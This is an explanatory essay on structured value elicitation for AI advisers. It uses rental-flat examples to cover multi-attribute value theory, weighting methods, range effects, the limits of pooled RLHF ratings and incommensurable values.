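# Structured value elicitation for AI advice that fits individual preferences

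## What it means for advice to respect a person's tradeoffs

Ruth and Daniel each ask an AI adviser (here, a chatbot or agent built on a large language model) which of two flats to rent. Flat A costs 1,200 a month and has a 50-minute commute, while flat B costs 1,500 and has a 20-minute commute. Ruth has little money to spare and reads on the train, so flat A suits her. Daniel has to reach the nursery before it closes, so flat B suits him. The facts about the flats are the same for both, and neither has misunderstood anything. They differ in their tradeoff, meaning how much extra rent a shorter commute is worth to them, so an adviser that gave both the same answer would be wrong for one of them.

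Structured value elicitation means asking people questions of a fixed form about their tradeoffs and calculating which option best fits their answers. The obvious alternative is to let them describe their preferences in their own words. Whether the structured method makes advice fit the individual better is an empirical question, and asking it precisely requires some defined terms.

### Scoring the two flats

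An *attribute* is a feature that matters to the person and differs between the options. The attributes here are rent and commuting time. Each needs a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Rent scores 0 at 2,000 a month and 1 at 1,000, while the commute scores 0 at 60 minutes and 1 at 10 minutes. Scores between these endpoints are linear.

A *weight* measures how much moving from the worst to the best level of one attribute matters compared with the same move on the others. The weights add up to one. Suppose Ruth puts 0.8 on rent and 0.2 on the commute, and Daniel puts 0.5 on each. A flat's *additive score* is the sum of its attribute scores, each multiplied by that attribute's weight. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, writes this as v(a) = Σ w_j v_j(a), where v_j(a) is the score of option a on attribute j and w_j is the weight of that attribute.

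| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent score (1,200 and 1,500 a month) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Commute score (50 and 20 minutes) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ruth's total (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Daniel's total (weights 0.5 and 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

For any rent weight w, flat A scores 0.2 + 0.6w and flat B scores 0.8 − 0.3w. The scores are equal at w = 2/3, so the recommendation is A above that weight and B below it. The threshold can also be expressed in money. Flat B costs 300 more a month and saves 30 minutes, so a renter who would pay exactly 10 a month per minute saved would be indifferent between the two. Ruth's weights imply a price of 5 a minute, and Daniel's imply 20.

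A weight means little without the range of its scale. If the scales ran only between the two flats, from 1,200 to 1,500 and from 20 to 50 minutes, the recommendation would flip at a rent weight of one half, even though nobody's preferences had changed and the break-even price was still 10 a minute. The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) calls a scale local if its ends come from the options themselves, and global if the analyst sets its range independently of them. The wider ranges used here are global, so a third flat can be added without changing the existing scores or the weights.

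Adding up attribute scores is legitimate only if the attributes meet certain independence conditions (Eisenführ, Weber and Langer, 2010). If they do, the same arithmetic can compare ways of answering a question as well as things to rent. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether language models can discover what a user wants, describes two patients who need the same medical explanation. Empathy and technical jargon are relevant in both cases, but one patient gives the most weight to empathy and plain language, while the other wants medical terminology and is indifferent to the tone. *PrefDisco* grades an answer from 0 to 5 on each attribute and scores it by the weighted sum.

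Advice respects a person's tradeoffs when it recommends the option that scores highest under that person's own weights. The adviser doesn't need to know whether Ruth's weight is 0.8 or 0.75, since both are above two thirds. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule, with apartment choice as one of its cases. If the same apartment is best under every preference the person might still have, the adviser should recommend it without asking. If each possible preference has a feasible best apartment but no apartment is best under all of them, the adviser should ask the question that decides between them. If no apartment meets the budget and commute limits, more questions about preferences won't help, and the adviser should propose relaxing a limit.

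The definition also doesn't settle what a person should choose. The Government Analysis Function's guide describes the method as prescriptive, meaning that it calculates which decision would be consistent with the preferences someone has stated. Because the calculation rarely captures every nuance, the guide treats it as an aid to the decision-maker, not a replacement. If Daniel recoils when flat B ranks first, the most likely explanation is that the model leaves out something he cares about.

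### Learning the weights

*Structured elicitation* uses questions of fixed form, such as ratings, rankings, tradeoffs or choices between pairs, and builds an explicit model of a person's preferences from the answers. A tradeoff question for the flats might be "How much more rent would you pay each month to cut the commute from 50 minutes to 20?" Ruth answers 150 and Daniel 600. Dividing by 30 gives the price each puts on a minute, and combining those prices with the ranges of the rent and commute scales gives rent weights of 0.8 for Ruth and 0.5 for Daniel. More elaborate systems choose their questions as they go. In *GUIDE* (2026), direct comparisons between attributes shift the ratio of their weights, and the software picks each new question by its expected information gain.

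*Free-form dialogue* learns preferences through open conversation or a written description, without an explicit preference model. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an essay on AI agents as participants in markets, gives a good example. A worker on a platform for paid research studies wrote that they like games and puzzles and never take a task that lasts over 30 minutes, pays under $10 an hour or requires an audio recording. A language model can do a lot with that description. But it contains only likes and hard limits, with no rate of exchange between them, so the model can't tell from it whether the worker would prefer a dull task at $18 an hour to a puzzle at $11. Similarly, Ruth and Daniel could both sincerely write that they want somewhere affordable without too long a journey.

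The two methods differ in whether the advice is based on an explicit model of the person's preferences, not in the style of the conversation. A chatbot that talks naturally is still doing structured elicitation if it fills in a table of weights in the background. Asking a neat list of questions doesn't count as structured elicitation if the chatbot then answers without using such a model.

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices imply they want. Daniel's answer of 600 is a stated preference; if he has turned down three cheap flats at the end of the line, his refusals reveal a similar preference. Either kind can be given to an AI agent as its instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compares the two using lotteries. Each subject chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling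 an AI agent how to choose on their behalf. One agent received the choices, another received the prompt, and both predicted what the subject would choose in 13 new pairs.

Ellis and Huang measure success by the match rate, a form of *held-out accuracy*, which is the share of a person's later choices, not used for fitting, that a method predicts correctly. Nearly everyone takes the cheaper of two otherwise identical flats, so a method can predict many choices correctly without any information about the individual. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, therefore use a pooled model, fitted to everybody at once, as the baseline for predictions that use personal information. Only the improvement over the pooled model is evidence of personal fit.

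*Regret* is the utility of the best available option minus the utility of the recommended option, with the additive score standing in for utility here. Recommending flat A to Daniel gives a regret of 0.15 points, which at his weights is worth 300 a month. Flat B is also better for a renter with a rent weight of 0.65, but by only 0.015 points. Held-out accuracy counts recommending flat A as one miss in either case, while regret reflects how much worse the error is for Daniel. However, computing regret requires the person's true weights, which are known only in simulations. Accuracy can also mislead because people sometimes choose badly. If Daniel signs for flat A in a panic, a method that predicted this is scored as correct, even though flat B is better by his own weights.

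### Three places where the advice can go wrong

Suppose Daniel ends up with a recommendation for flat A. The fault may lie in articulation, in representation or in application.

*Articulation* fails when the person cannot say what they want. Daniel might tell the adviser that rent matters more to him than the commute because he generally worries more about rent, without having thought about what half an hour a day is worth to him. Even an accurate ranking may not determine the recommendation, because it allows any rent weight from one half to one, and the recommendation changes at two thirds. According to *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024), people find weights harder to specify than rankings. People also leave attributes out. In Ellis and Huang's example, a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a ticket with an extremely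 long layover, which the traveller would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

A person may also have no settled preference to report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that existing approaches assume fixed, stable and consistent preferences, and counts this as a difficulty even with a single user.

*Representation* fails when the person has stated a preference and the system records it wrongly or has no attribute for it. For example, Daniel says he would pay 600 more for the shorter journey, but the adviser notes "would like a short commute, budget-conscious" and proceeds as if his rent weight were 0.7. Or he mentions that he works from home two days a week and needs quiet, but the model has no attribute for noise.

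*Application* fails when the system has recorded the right weights but does not follow them. For example, the recorded weights are 0.5 and 0.5, but the adviser still recommends flat A, perhaps because it got the sum wrong or because "cheaper" is a common reason for recommending a flat.

Shahidi and colleagues divide the design of an agent in nearly the same way, into eliciting a person's preferences and making sure that the agent honours them. They separate two problems in elicitation: the person's "articulation limits" and the agent's "synthesis limits", which are its failures to interpret what the person stated, whether through poor inference or invention. They expect the agent's limits to shrink as models improve, while the person's may persist. If they are right, better models will still need to ask good questions, because even a model that interprets Daniel's paragraph perfectly has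 only the vague information he put in it.

These problems also need different remedies. When people have trouble articulating their preferences, the assistant should ask better questions or show them patterns in their own behaviour. For example, Shahidi and colleagues imagine a home-buying assistant that notices a buyer is drawn to large windows and nearby parks, which the buyer never mentioned. When the assistant records preferences wrongly, it should read the weights back to the person to check them. When it applies the weights wrongly, developers should move the calculation out of the language model.

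The recommendation alone rarely identifies the fault and can even hide it. An adviser that records Daniel's rent weight as 0.3 still recommends flat B. The error shows up later, when a third flat becomes available at 1,200 with a 40-minute commute. That flat scores 0.8 on rent and 0.4 on commute. At Daniel's true weights it totals 0.60, close to flat B's 0.65, but at the recorded weights it totals 0.52 against flat B's 0.71. If the third flat were slightly better, it would be the right choice for him, but the adviser would still rank it below flat B.

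### Why pooled ratings do not contain one user's weights

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the standard version assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences.

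If 100 renters compare the two flats, 60 with Ruth's weights and 40 with Daniel's, 60 per cent will choose flat A. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each option a utility u and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)). To match the 60 per cent, the fitted utility of A must exceed that of B by ln 1.5, about 0.41. These utilities would describe one hesitant person who mildly prefers flat A, but none of the 100 renters fits that description.

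Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information about the rater "hidden context". They prove that, given unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, the learned utilities rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by how often raters prefer each one to the alternatives. With two flats this is a majority vote, which ignores how much anyone minds. Flat A wins by 60 Ruths to 40 Daniels, even though recommending it to everybody costs the Daniels the equivalent of 300 a month each, or 12,000 in all, while recommending flat B to everybody would cost the Ruths 150 each, or 9,000 in all. The paper's higher-stakes hypothetical is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback would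 make the chatbot mention the grant less, which would slightly benefit the majority but seriously harm the students who need it.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, concludes from cases like these that developers should train for the individual. A narrower point matters more for advice. Pooled ratings teach a model that nearly everyone likes low rents and short journeys, but people weigh the two differently, and the model has to learn a particular renter's weights from another source. Deployed systems usually add information about the user to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X*. That helps Ruth only if the added text contains her tradeoff in some form and the model acts on it.

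### What different kinds of evidence can detect

Decision theory can establish which preferences an additive score can represent and how many answers are needed to determine the weights. For instance, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that learning d weights to within an error ε from pairwise comparisons takes, in the worst case, a number of questions that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). Such results assume that the person can answer the questions, so they cannot be used to detect when someone is unable to.

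Testing articulation requires real people. Researchers can ask Ruth for the same weight in two ways, and if she answers 0.8 to one question and 0.5 to the other, at least one of them has failed to measure a settled tradeoff. Researchers can also test whether what people say predicts what they choose, but a gap between the two is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues, who study people's stated priorities for AI answers alongside their ratings of actual answers, list several possible causes. People may lack insight into their own judgments, which is a failure of articulation. The researcher's measure of "informative" may not match what the rater meant by the word, which is a failure of representation. People's weights may also change with the request. Even an apparent match may be misleading, because it may come from averaging over many raters.

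Audits of language models can isolate application by giving the model explicit weights and checking whether its recommendations follow from them. When the preferences are described in prose, an audit also tests representation. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ask a model what a described person would pay for each of two items, and separately how much one price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. For Daniel, the first two answers should differ by 600, and the third should be that flat B could cost 300 more. Ford and colleagues state that this measures internal coherence and not accuracy for the person, since a model could give consistent answers that misrepresent Daniel's preferences.

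An experimenter can calculate regret exactly by testing with simulated users, where a language model plays a person whose preferences the experimenter fixed in advance. But these tests largely leave out the difficulty of articulating preferences. The simulated users in *PrefDisco* answer each question factually and volunteer nothing more, so they may leave preferences unstated but are never unsure of them. Kirk and colleagues ran one experiment with both human participants and simulated copies of them, which allows a direct check on how far the copies can be trusted.

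Patient decision aids set out the options in a medical decision and often help patients work out what matters to them. Randomised trials of these aids test whether people end up with choices that agree with their values. Because patients usually do the final weighing themselves, the trials are better evidence about how people articulate their values than about whether a machine applies weights correctly. Studies of people using AI elicitation systems cover the whole process from question to recommendation. When the advice in these studies doesn't fit a person's preferences, it is often hard to tell where the process went wrong, because the only record of the person's weights is the one the system produced.

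## How a multi-attribute model represents tradeoffs

The arithmetic that favoured flat A for Ruth and flat B for Daniel comes from multi-attribute value theory, a branch of decision analysis. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, explains how someone who is confused about a choice can work out their tradeoffs by answering systematic questions. The theory gives the conditions that a person's preferences must meet for a weighted sum to represent them, and the questions to ask to find the weights.

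A function represents Ruth's preferences if it gives a higher number to whatever she prefers. For a finite list of flats, such a function exists exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. Her preferences are complete if, for any two flats, she either prefers one or is indifferent. They are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. No function can represent intransitive preferences like those in Morton's example of someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to hot chocolate and hot chocolate to tea.

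### When scores can be added

For a weighted sum to represent a person's preferences, their ranking must be consistent, and the rate at which they trade one attribute for another must not depend on the levels of the other attributes. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls two attributes preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences over those two do not depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed. Mutual preferential independence extends this condition to every subset of the attributes. With three or more attributes and some technical conditions, it guarantees that an additive model exists.

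Daniel's preferences could violate the condition because of noise. Suppose he could work at home three days a week in a quiet flat but would have to commute all five days from a noisy one. Suppose also that each minute cut from the journey is worth 20 a month to him when he commutes five days a week, and 8 when he commutes two. If flats A and B are both noisy, the 30 minutes that B saves are worth 600 to him, so he pays the extra 300 for B. If both are quiet, the same 30 minutes are worth 240, so he takes A. The noise level reverses his choice even though the two flats are equally noisy in each comparison, so no single pair of weights on rent and commute can reproduce both choices.

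The usual fix is to change the attributes. If the model replaces "minutes per journey" with "minutes of travel per week", Daniel's rate of exchange is constant again. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but, once she has one, cares little about the other. Replacing both attributes with the single attribute "somewhere to exercise" removes the interaction.

With only two attributes, there is no other attribute to hold fixed, so the additive model needs a different condition, which Morton calls the Reidemeister condition. Suppose a renter would accept a rent increase from 1,000 to 1,100 to cut their commute from 60 minutes to 50, and an increase from 1,500 to 1,580 for the same cut. The two increases are then worth the same to the renter. The condition requires that if the first is also worth a cut from 30 minutes to 18, the second is too. Morton's counterexample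 is a house buyer who, after paying a low price, can afford to throw parties in the extra space. After paying a high price, the buyer has no money for parties, and the extra space only means more cleaning. The value of the space depends on the price, so the model cannot assign it a fixed number of points.

An additive function that meets these conditions reproduces a person's choices, but choices do not show how strongly the person prefers one option to another. Morton also treats the scores as measuring strength of preference, so if one pair of options differs by 40 points and another by 20, the preference in the first pair is twice as strong. This requires an extra assumption, roughly that the felt worth of an improvement on one attribute does not depend on the levels of the others. According to *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), some popular textbooks, including Keeney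 and Raiffa's, do not mention the issue, and some published applications defend an additive model by citing preferential independence alone. The extra assumption matters for elicitation because several common question formats ask people to judge strength of preference directly.

### Multiplying when attributes interact under risk

A *value function* ranks outcomes that are certain, but a landlord may raise the rent, and a railway may cut its service. A *utility function* also ranks gambles, which are options with uncertain outcomes like these. The person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

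An additive utility function rates some gambles as equally good when many people would prefer one to the other. For example, a renter might choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives either the best rent and the best commute or the worst of both. The second gives either the best rent with the worst commute or the worst rent with the best commute. An additive function gives both gambles an expected utility of 0.5, whatever the weights. A cautious renter who wants to avoid a flat with both high rent and a long commute will prefer the second, because it guarantees one good feature.

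The multiplicative form can represent that preference. For two attributes it is

u = k_r u_r + k_c u_c + k k_r k_c u_r u_c

where u_r and u_c are the utilities of the rent and the commute, each running from 0 to 1, and k_r and k_c are scaling constants that do the work of weights. The interaction constant k is not free: the utility of the best possible flat has to be 1, and that fixes it. For any number of attributes the form is 1 + ku = Π(1 + k k_i u_i). If the cautious renter's constants are both 0.6, the formula becomes 0.6u_r + 0.6u_c − 0.2u_r u_c. The first gamble is still worth 0.5, while the second is worth 0.6.

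Keeney's survey gives conditions under which the utility function must be either additive or multiplicative. An attribute is *utility independent* of the others if the person's preferences among gambles on it do not change with the fixed levels of the others. With two attributes, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other. With three or more, it is enough that one attribute is utility independent of the rest and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the remainder. The function is additive if the scaling constants add up to 1 and multiplicative otherwise. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative and the attributes partly substitute for each other, as they do for the cautious renter. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive and a good level of one attribute makes a good level of another worth more.

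Both forms require the person to supply one utility function and one constant per attribute. Keeney thinks they are the practical choices for four or more attributes, and often a good approximation even where their conditions do not hold everywhere. Forms that allow more kinds of interaction between attributes need more constants. In an early application that Keeney describes, Yntema and Klem used such a form, with eight constants for three attributes, to model how 20 experienced US Air Force pilots judged the safety of a landing from the cloud ceiling, the visibility and the remaining fuel. They showed each pilot 40 pairs of situations, compared his choices with those the function implied, and judged the agreement satisfactory.

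Attributes can interact even when the outcomes are certain. Health economists measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of life by a number for its quality. Morton points out that a weighted sum would make no sense here, because it would give credit for excellent health during a life extension of zero length.

### From answers to numbers

*Direct rating* supplies the attribute scores for the additive formula. Morton's interviewer asks a house buyer living in the outermost of three zones to imagine that the house has moved to the central zone, and then that it has moved only to the middle one. If the second move would make the buyer two thirds as happy as the first, the middle zone scores 67 on a scale from 0 to 100. For a continuous attribute such as price, the interviewer can use bisection. The buyer picks a price between the highest and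 lowest so that the saving from the highest price to the chosen one feels as valuable as the saving from the chosen one to the lowest. That price scores 50, and repeating the step on each half fills in the curve, which need not be a straight line. Morton's buyer, looking at prices from £120,000 to £220,000, puts the halfway point at £180,000 because savings at the expensive end matter more.

Interviewers also use direct rating to measure importance. The person rates each attribute on a scale from, say, 0 to 10, and software divides each rating by the total to get a weight. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues, 2021) reviews exercises that help patients work out what matters to them. It classifies a rating scale as multicriteria decision analysis only if the ratings are used to calculate which option fits best, and it puts scales used on their own in a separate category.

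*Swing weighting* sets each attribute's weight by how much a person values its swing, the change from the worst level on its scale to the best. The interviewer asks Ruth to imagine a flat with the worst level of both attributes, at 2,000 a month and 60 minutes away, and to say which she would improve to its best level first. She chooses the rent, so the swing from 2,000 to 1,000 gets 100 points. She then rates the swing from 60 minutes to 10 against that. If she gives it 25 points, dividing each score by the total of 125 gives weights of 0.8 for rent and 0.2 for travel time. Daniel finds the two swings equally attractive, so his weights are 0.5 each.

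In the *tradeoff method* the person adjusts one option until it matches another. Ruth compares a flat with a rent of 1,000 and a 60-minute commute to one with a rent of 2,000 and a 10-minute commute, and prefers the cheaper one. The interviewer raises its rent until she no longer minds which she gets, at 1,750. Saving 50 minutes is therefore worth 250 to her, a quarter of the rent range, so the commute gets a quarter of the weight of rent. The weights are again 0.2 for the commute and 0.8 for rent. They also depend on the value curve for rent, which is a straight line here. Morton's buyer is indifferent between 500 square feet at £180,000 and 700 square feet at £220,000. On the buyer's curve the £40,000 difference is worth 50 points, so size gets half the weight of cost. If the curve were a straight line, size would get 0.4 times the weight of cost.

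*Pairwise importance ratios* are the basis of the analytic hierarchy process, which its inventor, Saaty, summarises in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (1999). For each pair of attributes, the person says how many times as important one is as the other, on a scale from 1 to 9, and the reverse comparison gets the reciprocal. With two attributes, a ratio of 4 gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. With more, the answers may conflict. Someone might call rent 3 times as important as the commute, the commute 2 times as important as quiet, and rent 8 times as important as quiet, where consistency would require 6. The method arranges the ratios in a matrix and uses its principal eigenvector as a compromise, which here gives weights of about 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* reports that in the United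 States, the scores that rank patients for donor lungs use weights that stakeholders supplied through this process. Morton notes the standing criticism that the process can reverse the ranking of options. A more basic difficulty is that a question like "how important is rent compared with the commute?" doesn't specify an amount of either.

*Conjoint* and *discrete-choice* tasks never mention importance. In a conjoint task the person rates or ranks complete descriptions of options, and in a discrete-choice experiment they pick one from each of a series of small sets. The analyst then works backwards to the weights, usually with the logit formula:

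P(a) = e^V(a) / Σ_b e^V(b)

Here P(a) is the probability of choosing option a from the set, the sum runs over all the options in the set, and V is a weighted sum of the attributes in their natural units. With two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose Ruth's choices yield a coefficient of −0.01 for each unit of monthly rent and −0.05 for each minute of commuting. Then V is 1.5 higher for flat A than for flat B, and she should choose A 82 per cent of the time. Dividing the commute coefficient by the rent coefficient gives her price of 5 a minute. Multiplying the size of each coefficient by its attribute's range gives 10 for rent and 2.5 for the commute, which scale to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The overall size of the coefficients reflects how consistently she chooses, so large coefficients may indicate a careful respondent rather than strong feelings. If both coefficients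 were half as large, her price per minute would be the same, but the predicted share for flat A would fall to 68 per cent.

Health researchers use two other formats to value a whole state of health rather than a single attribute. In a *standard gamble*, the person chooses between living the rest of their life in that state and a gamble that brings full health with probability p and immediate death otherwise. The value of p at which they are indifferent is the utility of the state. Gambles can also supply the scaling constants of the multiplicative form. The cautious renter's 0.6 for rent means that a guaranteed flat with the best rent and the worst commute is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the best flat and a 40 per cent chance of the worst. In a *time tradeoff*, the person says how many years of remaining life they would give up to avoid the state. Someone who would give up two years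 out of ten has valued it at 0.8. The two formats can produce different values for the same person, because answers to the gamble also reflect the person's attitude to risk, and the time tradeoff calculation assumes that each year of life counts equally. Morton adds that many people find questions about gambles confusing and irrelevant.

Ruth gave the same weights in every format because her answers were invented to be consistent. Real people's answers depend on how the question is asked, and laboratory experiments have measured this effect in detail.

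### Weights belong to ranges

A short formula gives the weight that a tradeoff needs on any pair of scales. If R is the width of the rent scale, T the width of the commute scale and p the price that a person puts on a minute, the commute swing is worth pT in money and the rent swing is worth R. The weights have to stand in that proportion and add up to one, so the rent weight is

w = R / (R + pT)

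On the original scales, R is 1,000 and T is 50, so the break-even price of 10 a minute gives a rent weight of 1,000 / 1,500, or two thirds. Now suppose the adviser excludes rents above 1,500, so the rent scale runs from 1,000 to 1,500. The same price now requires a rent weight of 500 / 1,000, or one half, because the difference between the best and worst rents is half as large.

| Price of a minute | Rent weight, scale 1,000 to 2,000 | Rent weight, scale 1,000 to 1,500 |
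|---|---|---|
| 5 (Ruth) | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 (break-even) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 20 (Daniel) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

An adviser that stored Daniel's rent weight of 0.5 and then shortened the rent scale would misrepresent his preferences. On the shorter scale, flat A scores 0.6 for rent and flat B scores 0, so with equal weights the two flats tie at 0.4, although he would pay twice the price difference to have B. The error would be worse for a renter with a stored rent weight of 0.6, because it would change which flat scores higher. That weight implies about 13 a minute on the original scale, which favours flat B, but only about 7 on the shorter one, which favours flat A.

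Even experienced planners can set weights without considering the range of each attribute. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes how a committee at Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an American engineering consultancy, weighted twelve goals in 1972. The first shortcoming he lists is that the committee did not explicitly consider these ranges. One goal was formal training, measured from 1, where every professional has only a bachelor's degree, to 3, where every professional has a doctorate. The meaning of a weight on training depends on whether the firm is considering that whole range or deciding whether to hire a few more people with master's degrees. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, treats swing weighting as critical to the method because it accounts for both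 the importance of each criterion and the gap between the best and worst options on it.

The same applies to free-form dialogue, where "Rent matters more to me than the commute" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how much rent and how much commute. Two people with identical tradeoffs may disagree about the sentence because they have different flats in mind.

### When crude weights are good enough

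Eliciting weights carefully would be unnecessary if rough weights led to the same recommendation. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, gives the best-known reason to think that they often do. He compared several ways of predicting a numerical outcome, such as a student's grades, from a handful of measurements. Each figure below is a correlation between the predictions and the actual outcomes. The regression weights were estimated on one set of cases and tested on another.

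| Task | Human judges (average) | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

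Equal weights outperformed the judges in every comparison and the fitted weights in all but the psychiatric one. Random weights with only the sign fixed did about as well on average as models of the judges' own policies. In the ellipse study, the experimenters computed each value by multiplying features in pairs, with no additive term, yet a plain sum of the features tracked it almost perfectly. When more of every attribute is better, an additive model can closely approximate a rule that isn't additive.

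Fitted weights predict worse than equal weights in small samples because they are unstable. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 observations per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do. By that standard, a dozen choices from one renter would be far too few to fit six weights from scratch.

These results do not transfer directly to advice. Dawes's models predict an outcome that does not depend on who predicts it, whereas an adviser tries to match a particular person's weights. An adviser using equal weights would recommend flat B to both renters. That suits Daniel, whose weights happen to be equal, but leaves Ruth worse off by the equivalent of 150 a month.

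Dawes says that the mathematical result behind this robustness holds generally as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated, but choices between serious options tend to violate that condition. If one person scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are attributes on standardised scales with correlation r, then the correlation between their scores is (4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r). When X and Y are uncorrelated, this is 0.80, so the two people largely agree. At r = −0.8 it is zero, and beyond that they tend to rank the options in opposite orders. In a housing market, cheap flats are usually far out. Once a renter has struck off every flat that is both dearer and further away than some other, choosing among the rest means trading rent against distance, so the negative correlation is strongest on the shortlist, where the renter needs the advice.

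Removing those options helps a good deal even without any weights. Dawes recounts a dispute in Denver in the 1970s over which bullet the police should carry. Hammond and Adelman, the researchers who resolved it, asked policymakers what a bullet should accomplish and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on three dimensions. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the dimensions equally. The resulting bullet stopped an attacker more effectively and was less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use, and the city council adopted it. Most of the gain came from naming the attributes because, as Dawes notes, all but eight of the bullets were inferior to some other bullet, and any weighting would have picked one of those eight.

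In Morton's house-buying example, the choice depends on the exact weights. A buyer compares five houses on four attributes and ranks the swings in the order cost, closeness, size, character. Swing weighting gives them 1, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.3 before normalisation, and House 2, a good all-rounder, wins with 65 points against 55 for House 3, which is cheap and large but remote. House 2 also wins with equal weights. The simplified method of Edwards and Barron (1994), in *SMARTS and SMARTER*, stops after the ranking and replaces the missing judgments with the average of all the weights consistent with it, here 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. With those weights House 3 wins, 64 to 61. The ranking was correct, but the formula gave closeness about half the weight of cost, while the buyer gave it 85%. Since House 2 and House 3 each win under some weights that fit the ranking, an adviser following the rule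 in *Ask, Relax, or Act?* would ask another question before recommending either.

### Values that resist a common scale

A more radical objection is that precise weights may not exist. Keeney and Raiffa present their method as a way to trade off "incommensurable objectives", meaning goals without a shared unit. Philosophers use the word for a problem that is harder to fix. Raz (1986), in *The Morality of Freedom*, calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equal in value.

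Suppose Ruth is choosing between a flat near her ageing father and a flat near the choir she has sung in for twenty years. After careful thought, she finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, taking 10 a month off the choir flat's rent would make it the better one. Ruth agrees that the lower rent improves the choir flat, but she still does not find it better than the flat near her father. No additive score, or any other single number per option, can reproduce these judgments, because the flat near her father would need the same score as the choir flat at both rents, while the choir flat would need a higher score at the lower rent. In the terms of Morton's theorem, her preferences are not complete.

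Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts that such cases exist but argues that the options can still be compared. On Chang's view the two flats are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. The two accounts differ over whether Ruth has compared the flats or found that she cannot. A simpler explanation is that one flat is better for her and she does not yet know which. An adviser should care which explanation is right, because it affects whether to keep asking questions. If Ruth does not know which flat is better for her, she has yet to articulate what she values and better questions may help, but if the flats are on a par, further questioning will only push her into inventing a weight.

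Raz's second argument is about the questions themselves. He thinks part of being a friend is refusing to put a price on the friendship, so someone who names the sum for which they would give up seeing a friend shows that they do not understand friendship, more than they reveal a weight. A tradeoff question about Ruth's father ("how much more rent would you pay to live ten minutes nearer?") comes uncomfortably close to asking for such a sum. Decision analysts answer that the choice imposes the tradeoff whether or not anyone asks about it. Morton argues that "which is more important, saving money or saving lives?" has no sensible answer, while "how much should we spend on this safety feature?" has one, and somebody has to give it. That reply is strong where a decision cannot be avoided, but it does not establish that the person had a rate of exchange before the question, or that they will give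 the same answer next week.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply the objection to AI. They argue that a utility function leaves out the possible incommensurability of human values, and that rationality does not require complete preferences. They propose aligning an AI system with normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant. The people affected would negotiate these standards. For an adviser on flats, the standards might well include helping people follow their own tradeoffs where they have them. The argument therefore counts most against a system that invents a complete ranking for someone who has only a partial one.

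A formal model does not have to rank every pair of options. The most cautious version is a partial order, which ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. In Morton's example, House 2 matches House 5 on cost, closeness and size and also has character, so House 5 can be ruled out without any judgment about weights. But this partial order does not rank flats A and B, or most pairs that people find difficult.

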